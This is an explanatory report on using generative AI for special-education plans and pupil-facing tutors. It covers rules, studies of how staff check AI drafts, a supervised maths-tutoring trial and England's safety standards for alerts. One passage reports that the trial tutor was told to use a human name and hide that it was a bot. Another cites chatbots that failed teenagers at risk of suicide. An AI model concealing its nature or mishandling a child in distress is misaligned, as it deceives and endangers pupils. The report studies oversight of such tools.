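Staff should not use generative AI to decide whether a child has a special educational need, or what provision or placement the child receives. They should not use it to support social, emotional and mental health needs either, although AI may direct pupils to suitable services. Any use of sensitive personal data needs approval and safeguards.

Drafting is harder to separate from deciding than this list suggests. The same module allows AI to draft support plans, which consist largely of proposed provision. If a SENCO accepts every strategy in a draft because they all look sensible, the AI has in practice determined the provision. Whether she has followed the guidance depends on how seriously she considered the alternatives, which nobody can tell from the finished plan.

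A school may use AI for a first draft of its contribution to an EHC plan and stay within the guidance, as long as a qualified person reviews it properly. The module's list of inappropriate uses includes "Writing or finalising statutory documents such as EHCP contributions without significant professional review", and just before the list, the presenter says that AI can help with "generating first drafts" while suitably qualified staff make the decisions. The subheading of Kenney's article in Schools Week is stricter, telling leaders not to let AI draft statutory documents like EHC plans, but Kenney gives the condition about professional review further down the article.

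The module doesn't define "significant", so a SENCO who corrects the spelling and one who spends an hour with the child's records could both claim to have met the condition. A quick check would lose the kind of discussion that Peter Reeves, who leads digital education at Abingdon House School, describes in the videos. He says that conversations at annual reviews lead staff to ideas they had not considered, and he wants AI to free up time for more of these conversations.

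### The European Union's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers only some of the tools in schools. Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education: admitting or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes (including when the results steer the learning), assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access, and watching for prohibited behaviour during tests.

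Whether an AI tutor is high-risk depends on what it does. A chatbot that explains fractions when a pupil asks is probably not high-risk. If it also marks her answers and uses the marks to choose what she learns next, it probably is, because it evaluates learning outcomes. Software that recommends which children should attend a special school would probably be high-risk too, because it helps assign them to institutions.

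A behaviour adviser like the one Owen's teacher used fits none of the four descriptions well, since the entry on prohibited behaviour covers only tests. This is odd, because bad advice about why a child tears up his work can set back his learning more than a badly chosen maths exercise. Since February 2025, a separate ban has prohibited schools from using AI to infer emotions from biometric data such as a child's face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons.

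Even if a tool's use is on the high-risk list, a company can claim an exemption if the tool does only a preparatory or narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. It cannot claim one for a tool that profiles people, so it would struggle to exempt software that uses school data to assess each pupil's abilities and behaviour.

Article 14 requires the company to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

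Article 26 requires the school to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The school must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, which for a young child would presumably mean telling the parents. IDEA gives American parents no equivalent right.

Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but each member state decides to what extent public bodies such as state schools can be fined. Nobody has to comply yet, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

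### What the professions expect

Therapists and behaviour analysts must also follow professional codes. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's 2023 code requires certified members to use independent, evidence-based clinical judgement and to put the interests of the people they serve first. The Behavior Analyst Certification Board's 2022 code requires interventions to be based on scientific evidence and assessment results.

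Both organisations wrote these codes before AI drafting became common, but the rules still apply because they cover the professional's decision, whatever software she used. A behaviour analyst who signed Owen's plan without an assessment of why he tears up worksheets would be in breach whether a chatbot or a colleague had written it. Both organisations can discipline members and withdraw their certification, which gives the codes more force than the guidance for teachers, although they usually act only after somebody complains.

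Speakers at the Council for Exceptional Children, the main professional association for special educators in the United States, have given a similar message. In *Who Gets to Belong?*, an episode of the Council's podcast Rewriting the Narrative, Olivia Coleman compares AI to a sous chef and reminds educators that they remain responsible for what reaches students. Capone, an interviewee in the Council's *How AI Can Empower Not Replace Educators*, says "AI doesn't know the student" and expects AI to draft documents while people keep making the decisions. These are the speakers' own views, not rules of the association.

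### Does responsibility come with the means to check?

Almost everyone who writes about AI in special education agrees that the professional remains responsible. This is right, since a company that has never met a child shouldn't decide on the child's support. But a teacher can be fully responsible for a plan without having had a fair chance to find its errors, and the rules vary in how much of a chance they give teachers.

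| Rule | Time for the check | Training for the check | Power to reject the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA | No minimum | Nothing on AI | Yes, for the team |
| Ohio's guidance | No minimum | Recommended for the whole team | Yes, for the team |
| DfE-backed modules | No minimum | The modules are the training | Yes, for qualified staff |
| Colorado's law, where it applies | No minimum | Required | Required |
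| EU AI Act, high-risk systems from December 2027 | "Necessary support", with no hours | Required | Required |
| US professional codes | No minimum | Members must be competent in the work | Members must use their own judgement |

Staff shortages probably limit the time teachers have to check AI advice. NPR reports that 45 US states had shortages of special education teachers in 2024-25, and that turnover is worse in schools that mainly serve low-income students. The Educating All Learners Alliance's *Short on Resources, Special Educators are using AI* reports that because of such shortages, districts often struggle to complete assessments, update plans and include what parents tell them. Where shortages are worst, teachers therefore have the strongest reason to use AI but are likely to have the least time to check its advice.

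AI saves time that a school could spend on checking. In Mesquite, where the drafting tool can save more than two hours per plan, a teacher with 20 pupils might save up to 45 hours a year. If she spent an extra half-hour comparing each draft with the child's records, she would still save up to 35 hours. But the district's special education director, Matthew Morris, told Peetz Stephens that the saved time had eased burnout and given staff more time with students. Those are good uses of the time, but they leave less of it for checking.

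Sometimes AI saves time by doing the reading that a person would need to do to check its work. Chris Loveday, vice principal of Barton Peveril, an English sixth-form college, describes in the DfE-backed videos a system that takes in records from students' previous schools and fills in forms about their access arrangements, such as extra time in exams. It saves about an hour per student because a person no longer has to read everything and pick out the main points. Someone who checks only the completed form can see whether it makes sense, but to find out what the system left out, they would have to read the records, which would take up much of the hour saved.

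Training is nominally more common, but it is unclear how many teachers it reaches. Few teachers in the CDT survey had learned to check AI systems in their training, and the 44,000 downloads of the English modules don't show how many people finished them. Knowledge of AI is also not enough, because a teacher who isn't sure what a good goal for a child looks like will find it hard to reject a bad one that reads well. Coleman, who has examined thousands of IEP goals, says on the podcast that even well-trained educators can feel unprepared to develop truly individual plans.

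Heavy use of AI could make this worse over time. The presenter of the DfE-backed module warns that new teachers who leave lesson planning to AI may not develop the reasoning that distinguishes expert teachers. The warning is about ordinary lessons, but it probably applies to behaviour plans and IEPs too, because teachers learn to ask why a child leaves his seat partly by writing the plan themselves.

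Most of these rules let the professional reject a draft, but that doesn't necessarily mean she can refuse to use the tool. In English schools, someone above the teacher often decides which tools are safe to use. Irina Kovacs, who teaches art and English at Challney High School for Boys, says in the videos that she proposed two or three image generators and that her trust approved one. That procedure protects pupils' data and controls which tools a teacher may use, but it doesn't determine whether she may decline one that the school has chosen.

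EU law comes closest to giving reviewers a right to refuse to use an AI system. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, and under Article 26, the school must give her the authority to do so. Colorado's October draft rules would protect a reviewer from retaliation, but only when she reviews a decision that someone has challenged. In the US, IDEA gives neither protection to a special education teacher whose district adopts a drafting tool. If she finds that correcting the tool's drafts takes longer than writing a plan herself, she needs her manager's agreement to stop using it.

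## How do teachers and therapists check a draft before it is used?

To check an AI draft, a teacher has to compare it with something outside it, such as a textbook, a test result or what she knows about the child. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, found that teachers also decide which tasks to give AI largely by whether they could make that comparison. They interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and a student in Punjab, Pakistan, and recorded the teachers' positions on twelve tasks. The interviews covered ordinary teaching, not special education.

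Nine of the 13 teachers would let AI draft a lesson plan or do most of the work on one, but none would let it draft the learning objectives. Eleven did not use it to encourage students or support them emotionally. Farooq and colleagues call this pattern standard-anchored delegation, in which teachers hand over work when a standard outside the model defines a correct result and they can apply it themselves. One computer science teacher found that only three or four questions in a twelve-question paper written by AI matched the textbook. He still uses AI for tests because he can check each paper against the book.

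A standard for checking drafts is little use to a teacher who doesn't know the subject. One teacher twice failed to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI support, and the lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. Some government-school teachers refused to use AI for marking, even for quizzes with an answer key, because they thought students expected to see the teacher's own effort.

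The teachers described their own practice, and the researchers did not watch anyone check a draft. The researchers also note that Pakistan's exam system gives textbooks unusual authority. Special education has few comparable standards, and no textbook states what a particular ten-year-old should achieve by next June. The annual goals in an IEP most closely resemble the learning objectives, which none of the Punjab teachers would hand over to AI.

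### Who can verify which part

Leila, an invented ten-year-old pupil, has a language disorder and tires quickly when she writes. An AI draft of her plan makes four recommendations that sound reasonable but are wrong for her: a goal for retelling stories in order, pronunciation practice twice a week, a pencil grip with daily handwriting exercises, and a five-minute break whenever she puts her head on the desk.

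| Reviewer | What the reviewer can verify | What the reviewer might notice in Leila's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Class teacher | Curriculum and daily performance | She already retells stories well but gets lost in science instructions |
| Special education teacher or SENCO | Fit with the whole plan | Pronunciation practice takes her out of science, where she most needs support |
| Speech therapist | Method for speech and language | Her speech is clear, and her difficulty is in understanding long sentences |
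| Occupational therapist | Method for movement and hand use | Her grip is fine, but her arm tires, so typing would help more |
| Behaviour analyst or psychologist | Function of the behaviour | She puts her head down only during writing, and the break gets her out of it |
| Teaching assistant | Whether adults can carry out the plan | He works with another pupil in that lesson, so nobody can supervise the break |

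The special education teacher is often the only person who reads the whole draft. She would probably notice the timetable clash, and she could ask the class teacher about the story goal. The pronunciation practice would be harder for her to question, because it looks like ordinary support for a child with a language disorder unless she knows a good deal about such disorders.

A speech therapist who reviewed the draft alone could miss different problems. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Pediatric Speech-Language Pathology vignettes* (2025) explains that school therapists, unlike clinical therapists, must write goals that follow state standards and help the child take part in lessons. A therapist used to clinical work might therefore approve a sound language exercise that does not help Leila in science. The same paper reports that new therapists often rely on banks of generic goals, so some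 would have little to compare an AI goal with except another generic goal.

Having each specialist approve one page doesn't fully solve the problem either, because some faults show only when the pages are read together. An occupational therapist might support Leila's breaks because writing tires her, while a behaviour analyst might oppose them because they end the task. Both have a point. A better plan would let her type her answers and ask for a short rest before returning to them, but writing that plan requires both specialists' knowledge. They also have to understand each other, and *School-Based Transdisciplinary Teaming to Maximize Behavioral Supports* notes that school staff vary in how well they understand applied behaviour analysis (ABA), the discipline in which behaviour analysts train.

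The teaching assistant and the class teacher are most likely to know whether a plan is workable. In Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026), Danielle Waterfield, a University of Virginia researcher and former special education teacher, recalls a colleague with a class of 30 in which 20 pupils were entitled to preferential seating. Each plan may have been sensible, but the colleague could not see how to carry them all out. A reviewer who reads one plan at a time in an office would miss this problem.

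### One draft in Mesquite

Solara, a drafting tool that the Mesquite district in Texas developed with the software company Panorama Education, divides the work between software and staff more carefully than a general chatbot does. If Leila went to school there, Solara might flag that her science marks had fallen since January, and her teacher would use that trend to write a goal. The tool would not recommend support, so staff would choose between options such as shorter instructions and extra vocabulary teaching. If the teacher then forgot to fill in a section of the plan, the tool would highlight it.

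Highlighting a blank field in a draft is safer than filling it with a guess, but it catches only missing information. It would not catch a reading score from two years ago or a goal copied from last year's plan.

The flag also influences what the teacher thinks about. A teacher who starts from falling science marks will probably write a science goal, although the cause might be the long spoken instructions Leila gets in every subject. The teaching assistant may have noticed this, but Solara can't use an observation that nobody has entered. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told Peetz Stephens that AI can give too much weight to one piece of information, assume something untrue about a student and not show what its recommendation is based on. When Vance used AI to decide which bills to pay first, it assumed she was financially irresponsible. She found out only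 because she knew how to read the output behind the chat, which few teachers reviewing a draft would know how to do.

Parents in Mesquite may not know to ask about such assumptions. The district sent families no separate notice about the platform, reasoning that it supports existing administrative work and doesn't change services or IEP requirements.

#### What the saved time had been for

By Mesquite's figures, preparation took up to three hours before the change and takes about 45 minutes now. The first figure is a maximum and the second is typical, so the usual saving must be less than two and a quarter hours. If the tool halved preparation time, according to the article's headline, a typical plan used to take about an hour and a half.

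The district has not said how much of either period teachers spent checking. Part of the saving was surely clerical. Mary Acebu, the Californian teacher who customised her own chatbots, told NPR that she used to need about 45 minutes to write three or four goals, and that she had to search for the right standards in a state binder at least five inches thick. If the chatbot picks the right standard, the pupil loses nothing when her teacher no longer does that search by hand.

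Gathering a child's records by hand can also catch errors, because a teacher who copies figures from one system to another reads them. She may notice that a pupil's absences all fall on swimming days, or that two test scores can't both be right. Nobody planned or recorded this as a check, so a district that automates this work can remove the check without deciding to. Mesquite could estimate the loss by having a few teachers also prepare some plans by hand, then counting the errors and omissions that only the hand-prepared versions reveal.

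Teachers will find it hard to make up that reading at other times of day. Elizabeth Bettini, who studies special education teachers' working conditions at Boston University, told Blad that these teachers work about ten hours a week outside the school day, mostly on paperwork and case management. She also said that many schools set aside no time for IEPs.

### Goals written with ChatGPT

Supporters of AI drafting most often cite a 2025 study by Waterfield, Olivia Coleman and colleagues of 56 special educators from 22 US states. According to Edutopia, experienced teachers wrote IEP goals from a student profile covering the disability, past performance and areas of need, then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same information. The researchers compared the two sets on six aspects of quality, including clarity, measurability and timeliness. Blad adds that the ratings considered whether teachers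 in different classes could adapt and use a goal.

The ratings showed no statistically significant difference. Neither article names the version of ChatGPT, but the study came out in February 2025, so the model was much older than those in use by autumn 2026. Peetz Stephens reports that drafting with AI took significantly less time, even counting the time teachers spent reviewing and changing the text. This is better evidence on time than Mesquite's figures because it includes the time spent checking.

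The result is weaker evidence that the two kinds of goal are equally good. A study of this size can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is none. The teachers had also already thought through the profile when they wrote their prompts, which may have helped ChatGPT.

Less experienced teachers seem to gain more. Rakap found in a 2024 experiment that novice special educators who used ChatGPT wrote more comprehensive goals for children with autism than a control group. A review of this research in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026) reports that the novices' goals also scored significantly higher and took less time to write. In *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (2024), Rakap and Balikci randomly assigned 30 teachers of autistic preschoolers to write goals with or without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group again scored higher.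 The control group mostly wrote goals about behaviour and early academic skills, while the ChatGPT group also covered communication, social and motor skills, and self-care.

That wider range may include needs the control group overlooked, but also needs that ChatGPT associates with autism and that a particular child doesn't have. A quality rating can't distinguish the two, and novices, who gain most from the draft, are probably also the least able to do so.

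#### A well-written goal can be wrong for the child

When a teacher writes from a profile, the profile is all there is to know about the student. Nobody can object that its reading score is out of date or that it leaves out what happens in science, which are the kinds of errors that matter most in a school.

Leila's story goal is "By June, Leila will retell a five-event story in order in four out of five attempts." It would score well in such a study because it is clear, measurable and has a date, even if she had been able to do this since she was seven.

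Harkins-Brown, interviewed by Government Technology, distinguishes procedural compliance, the "nuts and bolts" of an IEP, from substantive compliance, which means that the document reflects what the child needs. The hope is that AI will help with the procedural part and leave the team more time for the substantive part. The ratings suggest that ChatGPT can help with the form of a goal. Whether teams spend the time saved on the child's needs depends on the school.

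Casey Celeste, a special education teacher who worked with Waterfield in a coaching programme, told Edutopia that she types in everything she knows about a child, except the name, before asking AI for a goal. The result is usually "professional and perfectly worded", but because she supplied the facts, she can recognise one that has changed. Someone covering for her while she is on leave would find that harder.

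Waterfield and Coleman have also developed a checking framework that would help such a colleague. Teachers using it revise a plan until it accurately reflects the student's data, go through a checklist for bias, mark which parts AI wrote and document their edits. The record of edits is especially useful because it helps the next reader decide how closely to check the plan. If it shows that the teacher replaced the story goal after watching Leila in science, the reader knows that somebody compared the draft with the child. A reader who finds only punctuation corrections knows to check more carefully.

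### The standard for a behaviour plan

Teachers and therapists can check a draft behaviour plan against a functional behaviour assessment, which establishes what triggers the behaviour and what keeps it going. *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism* calls this standard practice and describes two forms. In an indirect assessment, people who have seen the behaviour fill in questionnaires or answer questions. In a functional analysis, a professional changes the conditions and observes how the child responds.

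An indirect assessment of Owen, the boy in the earlier example who tears up worksheets, might begin with his teacher saying that he gets upset. Teachers without training in behavioural assessment tend to misjudge the function of a behaviour when simply asked for it. In a functional analysis, someone might give Owen the same questions on paper and aloud to see whether he tears up only the sheets he has to write on. The teaching assistant's notebook falls between these two methods because it records ordinary lessons in which nobody changed anything on purpose.

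*Remote delivery of culturally adapted prevent-teach-reinforce for families with Chinese American families* shows how much work a careful assessment takes. Everyone involved with the child completed three checklists. A specialist spent about an hour and a half with each parent, helping with the checklists and writing down a hypothesis about what the behaviour achieved. The specialist then watched mother and child in the routine where the problem occurred, noting what came before and after each incident. Where the observations differed from the parent's account, the specialist and parent discussed the difference and revised the hypothesis. The assessments found that all the children were trying to escape something, as Owen was.

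The families in this study had young autistic children, and a school might organise the work differently. Even so, just the meeting with the parent took twice as long as Mesquite now needs to prepare a whole IEP. A chatbot can reduce the time needed to write a behaviour plan, but not the time needed to observe the child, and the plan can't be checked without that observation.

Once the assessment is done, checking the draft can be quick. If the assessment shows that Owen tears up paper to avoid writing, any step that then takes him away from the worksheet is suspect because it lets him avoid writing, and a deputy head who has met him only twice can see that. A school with very few hours of a psychologist's or behaviour analyst's time will usually benefit more from using them on the assessment than on the final sign-off.

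Farooq and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. Two teachers accepted AI wording for encouraging a student, and one of them had first written out the student's circumstances and so could compare the message with them. Farooq and colleagues recommend that AI tools ask teachers for the relevant standard before generating anything, and show it beside the output. A behaviour tool built this way would ask what happens just before and after each incident, and display the answer next to every strategy it proposed. If the teacher had no answer, the tool could tell her to observe the child first.

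The assessment can be poor too. Iovannone, Duble Moore and colleagues (2024, *Are We on Course Yet?*) were still examining whether schools' assessments and behaviour plans were technically adequate more than two decades after IDEA began to mention these documents. A reviewer who checks an AI plan against a weak assessment may approve one with the same flaws.

### How clinicians rate AI advice

Studies have mostly asked behaviour analysts which advice they prefer, rather than testing whether they can spot bad advice. Peck and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT versus clinician responses to questions in ABA*, showed 51 behaviour analysts unlabelled answers from ChatGPT-4 and expert clinicians. The analysts preferred the ChatGPT answers, agreed with them more and could not reliably tell the two apart. In a blind comparison by Kumar, Au and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized-ABA*, behaviour analysts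 preferred an AI treatment plan to a colleague's 65% of the time. Kumar and colleagues were building the product with an applied behaviour analysis (ABA) provider, so they had an interest in the outcome.

People can prefer text that is inaccurate, and neither result gives an error rate. But the results suggest that a specialist can't count on AI text to sound wrong. A behaviour analyst who approves a plan because it reads like a colleague's work still knows very little about whether it suits the child.

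There is better data on speech therapy. For *ChatGPT Responses to Questions About Clinical Decision Making*, Ramachandra, Dew and colleagues (2025) asked nine researchers in communication disorders to put questions from their own fields to the free version of ChatGPT-3.5. The nine researchers rated only 46% of the 162 answers as completely correct. The typical answer was "nearly all correct", so most of the faulty ones contained a small error in otherwise good advice, which is harder to notice than an answer that is wrong throughout. Ramachandra and colleagues warn that students and inexperienced clinicians may miss such errors.

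In *Assessing the response quality and readability of ChatGPT in stuttering* (2025), five speech therapists judged answers to eleven common questions about stuttering without knowing who had written them. They rated 83.6% of GPT-4o mini's answers as accurate, but only 63.6% as harmless. So in at least a fifth of cases, a therapist saw possible harm in an answer she considered accurate, which a check for accuracy alone would have missed. The therapists also mistook 45.5% of the AI answers for other therapists' work.

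These models were old by autumn 2026, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The questions were also general, so no therapist had to decide whether an exercise suited a particular child, such as a seven-year-old who stammers mainly when his brother interrupts him.

Plans and therapy materials are closer to what schools use. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Pediatric Speech-Language Pathology vignettes* cites a 2025 evaluation by Kim and colleagues in which AI-written speech therapy plans received ratings from "Needs Improvement" to "Meets Expectations". In *Digital Harf* (2026), a study by the developers of an Arabic speech therapy system, 11 therapists judged the system's AI-generated language exercises favourably 93.3% of the time and its picture descriptions favourably 86.1% of the time. About one in seven judgements of the picture descriptions were not favourable, so a therapist would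 still want to check the descriptions before a child sees them.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers* had three people score answers to 24 questions from each of three models, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 means identical scores. Agreement on scientific accuracy was 1 for ChatGPT and Gemini but only 0.63 for DeepSeek, where the raters differed over matters such as treatment costs and long-term management. Agreement on how understandable Gemini's answers were was only 0.45. The raters gave every ChatGPT and Gemini answer the same accuracy mark, near the top of the range, so the test could not show whether they would agree about a bad answer. If a school has only one therapist, the verdict on a borderline plan may depend partly on which therapist it has.

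Some developers have tried to automate part of the review. *Virtual Speech Therapist* (2026) describes a planner for stuttering therapy in which a second AI agent critiques the draft against written criteria, to stand in for a therapist's review. This agent might well catch discouraging language or a strategy that doesn't match the type of stuttering the system detected. It can't account for a child's dread of reading aloud because classmates once laughed at him, unless someone has entered that information.

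Another approach is to link the AI's judgements to evidence that a human reviewer can check. *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (2026) presents ASDchat, which analyses a video of a child and ties its judgements to behaviour at particular times in the recording. A psychologist who has never met the child can watch that part of the video and reject a recommendation if the behaviour isn't there. On 100 recordings, ASDchat's hallucination rate was 11.1%, compared with 66.3% for a version trained without timestamped evidence. However, it scored only 52.9% for locating the behaviour at the right time, so the reviewer would often have to search around the timestamp.

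## How can an adult supervise an AI tool that talks to the child directly?

An adult can approve each chatbot message before the pupil sees it, but the pupil has to wait while the adult reads. Alternatively, software can monitor conversations live and alert an adult to some of them. This lets one person cover a whole school, but that person sees only the conversations the software flags.

### A tutor behind every message

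The best evidence on approval comes from maths lessons in ordinary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a test of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The pupils' classes already spent an hour a week on Eedi, an online maths platform. Google built the model and Eedi runs the platform, so both had an interest in a good result.

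The trial lasted seven weeks in May and June 2025. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint about their mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages alone or LearnLM would draft them for a tutor to approve, edit or replace. The same seventeen qualified teachers tutored in both kinds of chat. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, which made its task easier than a general chatbot's.

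LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, and the figure rises to 76.4% with those in which they altered only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The pupils' results were as follows, with 95% credible intervals in brackets (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, according to the researchers' statistical model):

| Pupil's answer after the help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor approval |
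|---|---|---|---|
| Same question correct at the second attempt | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
| Any later question in the unit correct | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
| First question of the next unit correct | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

Both kinds of chat clearly beat the hints within the unit. LearnLM's advantage over the human tutors is much less certain. Its lead on the next unit was 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and the researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. Pupils answered the next unit's question on the same day as the chat, so the result is weak evidence of what they remembered a month later.

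No pupil in the trial chatted with LearnLM unsupervised, so the results can't show how much the tutors' approval contributed to pupils' learning, if anything. The researchers report the pupils' age and gender, and their schools' exam results, eligibility for free meals and share of pupils with English as an additional language, but not how many pupils had SEN. Some probably did, since these were ordinary classes, but the results don't show whether the arrangement suited them.

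### What the tutors changed

The most common reason for an edit was pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM was instructed to teach by asking questions, and it often kept asking them after the pupil had the answer. One tutor described a typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate in context, and 19.5% changed its tone or persona.

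Pacing probably matters even more for some pupils with SEN. Leila, the girl with a language disorder in the earlier example, might solve an equation correctly but be unable to explain why her method works. Asking her "why" a third time would then test her language instead of her maths. A tutor who knew about her disorder would let her move on, but Eedi's tutors worked remotely and knew pupils mainly through the chat. LearnLM's instructions included the pupil's year group and predicted score but had no field for a disability. Having a maths teacher approve the tool's messages was valuable, but that teacher didn't know how the child learns.

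### Errors caught and errors made

In the trial, LearnLM made only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts (0.1%) and produced nothing harmful. In one error, it gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected it to 3. In another, it put Chinese characters in an English sentence.

The paper says that the researchers audited every draft, but its appendix on edits describes a narrower search. After the trial, tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten and found the five errors there. The appendix doesn't describe a second review of the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, where any errors they overlooked would be. LearnLM may therefore have made more errors than the five that tutors caught.

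This also means that the trial doesn't provide a catch rate, the share of all errors that reviewers detect and correct. The tutors caught five errors, but the published figures don't show how many remained in the drafts they approved. Five would be all of the errors if none remained, half if five remained, and one in ten if 45 remained.

A second reader could narrow this down by checking a random sample of the approved drafts. If she checked 300 and found no errors, the true rate among the approved drafts would probably be below 1%, which still allows up to about 27 errors in all. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, reports a check of this kind. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 from 20,000 real conversations, not just those that software had flagged. Six of the 600 mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources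 in all six. That is a better test than LearnLM's, although six cases are very few. A chatbot that failed one time in three would still get all six right about 9% of the time.

### How many pupils one adult can cover

Approval takes a lot of staff time. After the trial, the LearnLM Team ran a simulation in which six tutors played pupils and opened a new chat every minute until the tutor on duty couldn't keep up. Tutors managed an average of 2.3 chats at once when they wrote everything themselves and 3.5 when they supervised LearnLM's drafts. Supervised chats lasted longer (5.1 minutes against 3.9), so chats per hour rose only from about 35 to 41.

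If all 30 pupils in a class were chatting with the tool at once, the school would need nine adults to approve the messages. It would need fewer if only a few pupils were stuck at a time, but most schools don't have even one adult to spare. Approval is more realistic where a therapist or teaching assistant already works with one child or a small group.

Speed is also a concern. A typical supervised chat in the trial had about eight turns, so at 41 chats an hour a tutor would have to judge a message roughly every 11 seconds. That is enough time to spot a wrong sum, but hardly enough to consider whether a particular pupil has understood the last three messages. Automation bias could also develop at that pace, especially when about three drafts in four need no change.

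### What England expects of the product

When a tool answers a child without an adult's approval, the adult depends on what the software records and reports. The Department for Education sets out what that should be in *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards aimed mainly at companies that supply schools. It first published the standards in January 2025, and on 19 January 2026 it added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

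The standards are guidance, not law. They are mostly worded as "we expect" and set no penalties of their own, although they refer to laws that suppliers must already follow, such as data protection law and the Online Safety Act. A school can use them as a list of questions to ask before it buys a tool.

A product should log what pupils type and what it answers, and alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful content or discloses something that suggests a safeguarding problem. Before activating the product, the supplier should confirm the contact details of the designated safeguarding lead (DSL), the member of staff responsible for child protection concerns. High-risk alerts should reach the DSL "within an agreed timescale", which the standards leave schools and suppliers to settle. If a school doesn't ask what the timescale is, alerts could take until the next working day to arrive.

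The products should also look for distress. Signs in the standards include mentions of suicide or self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help", a sudden rise in requests for help, more use at night and repeated refusal to end a session. Depending on the case, the product should point the pupil to support or raise a flag with the DSL. It should also watch for signs that a pupil is becoming attached to it, such as repeated greetings, talk about family or feelings, and reluctance to stop.

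Under the standards, tools should have default time limits, prompts to take a break and a hard limit that pupils can't get round. A teacher can override the hard limit if she records why. The override could help a pupil who becomes very upset when an activity stops without warning.

The standards mention pupils with SEND in relation to filtering, which should adjust to risk, age and the user's needs. They don't specify the adjustment, which could make the filter stricter or looser. A stricter filter might protect a pupil who takes everything literally, but it might also stop a 15-year-old with a learning disability from getting plain information about puberty, which she may need more than her classmates do.

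Under the standards, products should also avoid names and characters that suggest a person, except in short role-play with a teaching purpose. LearnLM would probably not have met this expectation in its trial, which took place before the DfE added it. Its instructions were to use a human name such as Claire and not to let pupils know it was a bot. The researchers had told pupils beforehand that their tutors might use AI, and a real tutor approved each message. Without that tutor, the name would mislead pupils, and a pupil who takes words at face value would have little reason to doubt it.

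### When the warning sign is part of the disability

Several of the DfE's signals could mean something different in an autistic pupil. Tariq, an invented 12-year-old, types "Hello, I am Tariq" before every question because he starts every conversation that way. He also hates leaving an exercise unfinished, so he ignores the first two prompts to stop. By the end of the lesson, the software has counted nine greetings and two refusals, and it sends the DSL a warning about emotional dependence. Tariq's teaching assistant could explain both habits if the DSL asked her.

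It isn't known how often this would happen. The standards cite no research on how well the signals work for any pupils, with or without SEN. Under the standards, suppliers should test products with a "diverse and realistic range of potential users", so a school could reasonably ask whether autistic pupils took part and how many false alerts they set off.

It would make more sense to compare Tariq's use of the chatbot with his own normal use than to turn the signals off for autistic pupils, because he could become attached to a chatbot as easily as anyone else. Nine greetings are normal for him, but 40 might not be. Someone who knows him would have to tell the supplier or the DSL what his normal use looks like, and update it as he changes.

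The standards expect reports to teachers to show how personal and emotional each pupil's use of the chatbot is, without directly disclosing what the pupil wrote. This protects the pupil's privacy but could make a mistaken rating harder to notice, because a teacher who sees a high rating can't tell whether the pupil has been confiding in the chatbot or greeting it.

Assistive technology could cause a similar confusion. Under the standards, products should report pupils who let the AI do their thinking. The signs include pasting text into an answer box and accepting a long auto-complete suggestion. A pupil with dyslexia who dictates an answer in another program and pastes it in would show the first of these signs, even though every idea is his own.

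The signals can also miss a child in distress. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of research on young people in general, says that adolescents often mention suicide indirectly, casually and a little at a time. It reports that most chatbots offered crisis resources in tests that imitated this, but that some tests found serious failures, including one in which researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity". A pupil who writes in short, flat sentences or has few words for feelings gives the software even less to detect. A change in that pupil's habits, such as sudden use at night, may be a better clue than anything the pupil types.

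### Ten real concerns in 10,000 chats

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real crises are rare. Suppose pupils in a group of schools have 10,000 chats in a term, and ten contain a real concern. The software flags 90% of these, which gives nine true alerts and one miss. It also flags 2% of the other 9,990, which gives about 200 false alerts. Staff receive about 209 alerts, and roughly one in 23 is real.

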